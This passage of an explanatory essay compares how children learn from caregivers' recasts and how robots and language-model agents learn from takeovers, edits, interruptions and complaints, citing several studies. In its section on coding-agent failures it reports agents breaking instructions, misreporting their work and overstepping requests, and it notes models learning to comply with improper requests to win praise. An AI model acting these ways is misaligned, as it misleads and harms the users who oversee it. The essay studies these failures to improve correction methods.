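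So a learner can extract information about grammar from ordinary caregivers' replies without ever seeing the corrected form. This partly answers Marcus, because the model adjusts its grammar as a whole and doesn't need to repeat one sentence 85 times. But the model has an advantage over a child. Its reward model has already averaged over many conversations, so it gives the same utterance the same score every time, whereas a child gets one reply, and a "Hm?" may mean only that the caregiver didn't hear.

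Replies other than recasts may also help. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning* (2026) considers several that could serve as rewards, including structural alignment, in which an adult reuses the child's sentence pattern with different words. For example, a child says "I eat", and the adult answers "Mommy eats too". This would reward the pattern, and someone with only a takeover button can't give that kind of approval.

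### Recasts and takeovers side by side

| | Recast | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adults let many errors pass and also rephrase correct sentences | People miss bad actions and also take over for speed or preference |
| Delay | Comes right after the sentence | Comes after a reaction delay, or early because of a caution margin |
| Alternative | A corrected version of the same sentence | A recovery from the state the robot has reached |
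| Silence | Usually means nothing more than that the conversation went on | Can mean approval if the person is watching |
| Can the learner tell? | Only by comparing the reply with its own sentence | Yes, the software records the change of control |

The timing of a recast is easier to interpret than that of a takeover. An ungrammatical sentence does no damage, so an adult has no reason to cut in early, and the child knows which sentence the reply is about. But the child doesn't know which part of the sentence was wrong. Demetras and colleagues asked six judges whether mothers' implicit replies were about grammar, meaning or use, and the judges couldn't tell reliably. When Ben said "hat" and his mother asked "She has a hat on?", she might have been unsure about any of the three. After a takeover, the learner may have to guess how many seconds earlier the trouble began, but the person seldom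 has to ask what the robot was doing.

The alternative in a recast is also more trustworthy than the one in a takeover, because adults are more expert at speaking their own language than most supervisors are at steering a robot. Nearly everything parents say is grammatical, so a child who copies the reply will rarely go wrong. But Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that many of the corrections people made to a robot arm were no improvement.

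A child can infer very little from the lack of a repetition. With the repetition rates used above, any other reply lowers the probability that the sentence contained an error only from 50% to 47%. Recasts also become rarer for a different reason than takeovers. People take over less often as the robot improves or as they come to trust it, so fewer takeovers can mean that the robot is doing better. But parents' corrective replies to Adam and Eve became rarer while the children's errors continued, so a child who took the change as approval would have learned the wrong grammar.

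A clarification request is more like a stop than a takeover, because it keeps the child from getting the milk and doesn't show the child how to ask for it. But the child can try again at once, in the same situation, and find out whether the new version works, whereas a robot that someone has halted at the kerb usually has to wait until another delivery brings it there.

Contrast theory suggests that recasts and takeovers differ in where the correction begins. The recast "he went home" replaces "he goed home" from the first word. A takeover near the kerb shows the delivery robot only how to get away from the kerb, not what to do at the point where the drift began. To match a recast, the person would have to put the robot back at that point and drive the stretch properly. RaC's operators do part of this when they first return the robot to a familiar state. Jiang and colleagues' method comes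 closer, because it pairs each rejected plan with the movement the person made from the same position.

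## What do edits and interruptions tell a language-model agent?

When someone edits an email that an agent has drafted, the correction covers the same text as the mistake, as a recast does. But the person usually edits after the agent has finished. A coding agent, for example, may read files, change them and run commands many times before the user looks at the result, and a complaint about the result doesn't show which step went wrong.

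People correct these agents in four main ways:

| Correction | When it comes | Does it supply a better version? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | After the agent has finished | Yes, unless the person only deletes |
| Refused permission | Before a proposed action | No |
| Interruption | While the agent is working | Only if the person adds an instruction |
| Complaint in words | Usually after the agent has finished | Sometimes, as a description |

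An agent can most easily tell what a person objected to when they refuse permission, because the refusal concerns a single action that the agent has described but not yet taken. An edit shows more about what the person wants.

### Inferring a preference from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, treat the amount of editing as a cost. In each round t, the user supplies a context xₜ, such as notes for an email. The agent writes a response yₜ, and the user changes it to y′ₜ. The cost is

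cₜ = Δ(yₜ, y′ₜ),

where Δ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If each word is a token, changing "Dear Ms Lee, the parcel is late" to "Hi Ana, the parcel is late" costs 3. The agent tries to keep the total cost over all rounds as low as possible.

This cost measures the effort of an edit rather than its importance. Removing a wrong "not" has a cost of 1, while turning a paragraph into bullet points may have a cost of 100, so an agent that only minimises the total will prioritise format over accuracy.

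The researchers' framework, PRELUDE, has the agent guess the preference behind the edits and write it down in ordinary language. The user can then read the guess and correct it, and nobody has to retrain the model for each user. Their algorithm for doing this, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. It converts the new context into a list of numbers and finds the k most similar past contexts, with the preference it stored for each.
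2. If k is more than 1, the language model combines these preferences into one description.
3. The agent writes its response with that description in its instructions.
4. If the user changes very little, CIPHER stores the description it used. Otherwise, it asks the language model which preference best explains the edit, and stores the answer.

Step 4 treats light editing as approval. Gao and colleagues note that asking the model to explain an unedited response would not work, because the model would infer that the user has no preference.

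They tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 played the user and had a different hidden preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and questions and answers for film reviews. The agent didn't know which kind of document it had. The table gives the total edit distance, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
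| One preference for all documents, inferred from the early rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Past edits of similar documents shown to the agent | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Agent told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Its summaries still needed five times as much editing as those of an agent that was given the preference. In about half of the summary rounds, its description of the user's preference was closer to the right one than to any of the other four, compared with 20% by chance. Learning a single preference for all documents made the summaries worse than learning none, because the agent applied a style suited to one kind of document to the others.

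Three people also edited some of the summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those written by the agent that knew the preference. But the researchers had told them which preference to edit for, so this doesn't test whether people's own edits reveal what they want.

### Three ways to train on an edit

A language-model agent can treat a user's edited text as an example to copy, as the better of two versions when paired with the draft, or as a measure of how bad the draft was. Earlier sections described robots that learn from takeovers in each of these ways. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares the three uses of edits in theory and tests the first two.

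Copying works well only if people fix everything. Suppose that, whatever the draft, the user turns it into the ideal text with a probability of at least γ. Under the paper's assumptions about how people edit,

gap after one edit ≤ (1 − γ) × gap before,

where the gap is the distance between the probabilities of the texts produced and those of the best policy. A model that learns to copy the edits perfectly is left with the gap on the left. If γ is 0.9, at most a tenth of the original gap remains, but if γ is 0.1, as much as nine tenths may remain. Training the model to prefer the edited text to the draft avoids this problem in principle, since a partial improvement is still an improvement. It does need data that cover the relevant alternatives well.

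The experiments used the same two tasks, with a language model again playing the user. A thorough editor applied every preference on a hidden list, and a partial editor applied only some of them each time. The table shows the average edit distance in later use, as a share of the response's length. The later user was always thorough, so the columns differ only in who had edited the training data:

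| Training method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring edits to drafts | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training a model to copy a partial editor barely improved the summaries, as the theory predicts. Training it to prefer edits to drafts worked better for emails but made one set of summaries worse than no training did. Models trained this second way tended to repeat themselves, and the researchers had to trim the repetition. In the last row, a program tries the three trained models during use and increasingly selects the one whose responses need the least editing. This method was never the best but was always close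 to it.

Both studies simulate users who make changes only to satisfy a fixed list of preferences. Real people also edit because a meeting has moved or because they have thought of something new. An agent that looked for a lasting preference behind those edits would infer one that doesn't exist.

### How often people object to coding agents

The same difficulty arises when a user writes a new message, which may be a correction or simply the next request. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, defines pushback as a reaction against the agent's work or claims, such as saying that something is wrong, stopping the agent, or changing the approach because of what the agent did. A question counts as pushback if it casts doubt on one of the agent's choices, but not if it only asks for an explanation. Adding information that the agent could not have had doesn't count either.

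In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The agents took about nine actions per user message. A turn is the agent's work between two user messages. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected in writing after about 46%. Objections were therefore about ten times as common as interruptions, perhaps because half of the turns ended within about 20 seconds.

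In the same logs, about 59% of the code the agents wrote remained in the versions developers saved. Developers deleted most of the rest without rewriting it, which resembles stopping the agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes with experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. New users let the agent act without asking permission in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

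The two trends are consistent because users who turn off permission requests can no longer refuse a bad action before it happens, so they have to interrupt the agent instead. An agent that counted only interruptions might conclude that its work was getting worse, when its user had just changed how they supervised it. The figures also compare newer with older accounts, so part of the difference may come from who keeps using the product.

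Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions:

| Reason for the interruption | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

At least 19% of interruptions (the last three rows of the table) were not objections to anything the agent had done. An interruption, like a takeover, is weak evidence that something is prohibited until the agent knows the reason for it.

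Granted permissions are weak evidence too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying attention to what they're approving. A tired user may click "approve" without reading the request, so the click may be no more informative than silence.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20,574 sessions and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected an agent or pushed back. In 38% of these episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, such as a request to keep a change small. It had misread the request in 27%, misreported its own work in 23%, and gone beyond what the developer asked in 10%. An episode could belong to more than one category.

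Corrections in the largest category repeat a rule that the developer had already stated and the agent failed to follow, so inferring the developer's wishes more accurately would not have prevented these mistakes.

The logs also leave out many corrections, because Tang and colleagues could not see when developers silently rejected work or repaired it by hand. Among the episodes with a visible resolution, developers were most likely to fix the problem themselves when the agent had overreached, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to reverse. An agent that learns only from messages will therefore miss some of the clearest objections to overreach.

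Like takeovers, corrections become rarer as agents improve. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real coding sessions, better-performing agents needed markedly fewer corrections from a simulated user. That user could write messages but could not interrupt the agent or edit its files, so the benchmark doesn't cover interruptions or edits.

### Complaints in chat logs as training data

Chatbot logs contain far more corrections than any laboratory could collect, but they are hard to count. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and classed about 82% as neutral and 17% as negative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 first follow-ups. They counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as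 negative feedback, which probably explains much of the difference.

Users' praise and complaints don't reliably indicate the quality of an answer. Liu and colleagues found that messages whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised the model for going along with improper requests. *WildReward* describes the reverse case, in which a user complains after the model correctly refuses. In both cases, a model trained to seek praise and avoid complaints would learn to comply with requests it should refuse.

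Liu and colleagues therefore tried using what the complaints said. They took answers that had drawn a complaint and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new ones, either from the original request alone or with the complaint in view. They then trained two smaller models on the results. For comparison, they also used new answers to randomly chosen requests. The table shows the scores of one of the small models, Vicuna-7B, after training on WildChat data. MT-Bench consists of short questions written by researchers, and WildBench of longer requests from real users:

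| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the best result on the short questions but the worst on the long ones, where it did worse than no training. The other small model also did much better on WildBench without the complaints.

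One likely reason is that many follow-ups add a requirement. If a user asks for a chart and then for a label on its y-axis, the revised chart meets a requirement that was missing from the first request. A model trained on such pairs learns to add things nobody asked for, which does harm when the request was already complete. Results on logs from another chat service are consistent with this. An automatic judge preferred the complaint-based answer to the fresh one in 19% of comparisons when it saw only the original request, and in 48% when it also saw the complaint.

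Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had more success with a method that doesn't rewrite the answer. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. For each token yᵢ of the answer, the method calculates

Aᵢ = log [P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)].

The lower probability is the model's ordinary one, and the upper is its probability when the user's reply is also in its context. Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

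In the paper's example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence, and complains. With the complaint added to the model's context, "yes" remains a good start, but the words after it become less likely. If the probability of one of those words falls from 0.4 to 0.1, its A is −1.39. The method thus penalizes particular words, though the user objected to the whole answer. A follow-up unrelated to the answer should barely change the probabilities, so the model learns little from it.

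Training on 14,000 conversations raised the instruction-following score of an eight-billion-parameter model from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its win rate on a general test from 49.3% to 51.9%. None of its scores fell, but a smaller model got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. These results don't directly contradict those of Liu and colleagues, because the conversations came from a curated part of WildChat and the models and tests were different. The method also depends on the model interpreting complaints correctly. If the model gives in to an unjustified complaint, training will teach it to give in before anyone complains.

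### A deleted test file

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project. Among other things, the agent deletes a test file, a small program that checks whether logging in still works. The user restores the file and says nothing. At least three rules would explain this, and they predict different reactions to what the agent does next:

| Rule | Agent deletes a different test without asking | Agent deletes an old log file without asking | Agent asks to delete an obsolete test |
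|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete tests | User restores it | User accepts | User refuses |
| Ask before deleting anything | User restores it | User objects | User agrees |
| Keep this file | User accepts | User accepts | User agrees |

All three rules predict that the user would restore the login test, so the undo does not help the agent choose between them. It shows only that the user did not want this deletion, done in this way.

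The first two situations together would identify the rule, since each rule predicts a different pair of reactions. But the agent would have to make two more deletions that the user might not want. Asking permission is safer but less informative. A refusal would point to the first rule, but agreement would leave the other two possible, because a user who wants the agent to ask and a user who cares only about the login test would both say yes.

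An agent can learn more by asking about the rule itself, as in "Should I keep all tests, keep only this one, or check with you before deleting anything?", than by asking a yes-or-no question. Identifying which of three equally likely rules the user wants takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and a yes-or-no answer provides at most one. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this reasoning. If each question has m possible answers and divides the remaining possibilities evenly, the chance of a mistake after k questions is at most of order m⁻ᵏ.

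A reason can do the work of a question. Suppose the user restores the file and adds, "I still need that one." The second column gives assumed chances of hearing this under each rule, and the third applies Bayes' rule to three rules that were equally likely before:

| Rule | Chance of this remark | Probability after the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete tests | 5% | 6% |
| Ask before deleting anything | 15% | 19% |
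| Keep this file | 60% | 75% |

The person may still want the agent to ask before deleting anything, since someone who wanted that might also explain why this deletion was a mistake. "Please check with me first" would have favoured that rule instead.

A reason can also show when a rule expires. If the user says the test covers an unfixed bug, the agent can expect to delete the file once someone fixes the bug. If the agent stored only "keep this file", it would protect the file indefinitely.

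### Storing a rule that is too broad or too narrow

An agent that works for the same person over many sessions has to write its conclusion down, and the wording determines where the rule applies. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a household assistant asks Kate for her favourite drink and stores "Coke". The next day it brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea when she feels that way. The note was too broad, and it made the assistant confident enough not to ask. Liang and colleagues argue that questions beforehand can't correct this kind of confident error, so the agent also needs corrections afterwards.

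In the test file example, an agent that followed the rule "never delete tests" would leave the project full of tests for features that no longer exist. The user may not notice, since the agent has done nothing to object to. If the rule were "ask before deleting anything", the agent would ask about every temporary file, and the user might start approving requests without reading them, including the next important deletion.

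"Keep this file" is too narrow a lesson, because the agent may delete another test tomorrow and the user will have to correct it again. This is a nuisance if the project keeps old versions of its files, but if the new test exists nowhere else, the loss may be permanent. Such cases are rare. Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in 11 of their 16,118 episodes, one of which involved deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to the project's history.

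*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to identify when a user's correction should apply. When a user corrects the agent, a language model decides whether the correction should outlast the current task. It records the required behaviour with its scope, conditions and exceptions, and compares it with the rules already stored. A later correction can revise a rule, but only an explicit retraction removes one. Where possible, the system also prepares a check for the rule. It tests the check on generated examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it, and uses the check only if every example is classified correctly.

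The checks matter because remembering a rule doesn't ensure that an agent follows it. In one test, Zhou and colleagues used corrections one person made over about two months. Six models followed 31.6% of the relevant preferences with no rules, 54.0% with the relevant rules as text, and 70.1% with scoped rules and checks.

In a larger test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Luna broke at least one preference in 34.7% of rounds with TellOnce, compared with 73.6% with the best competing memory system. The agent completed its tasks about equally well with both. This measure counts only the times the agent broke a preference that applied, so it would largely miss a rule that the agent applied where it didn't belong.

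TellOnce bases its rules on the user's own words and leaves a rule inactive if its meaning or scope is unclear. This keeps it from storing "never delete tests" because of one undo. But it would learn nothing if the user restored the file without comment, and the agent could delete another test. The agent could instead keep all three rules as possibilities and ask the user which one applies before it next deletes a test.
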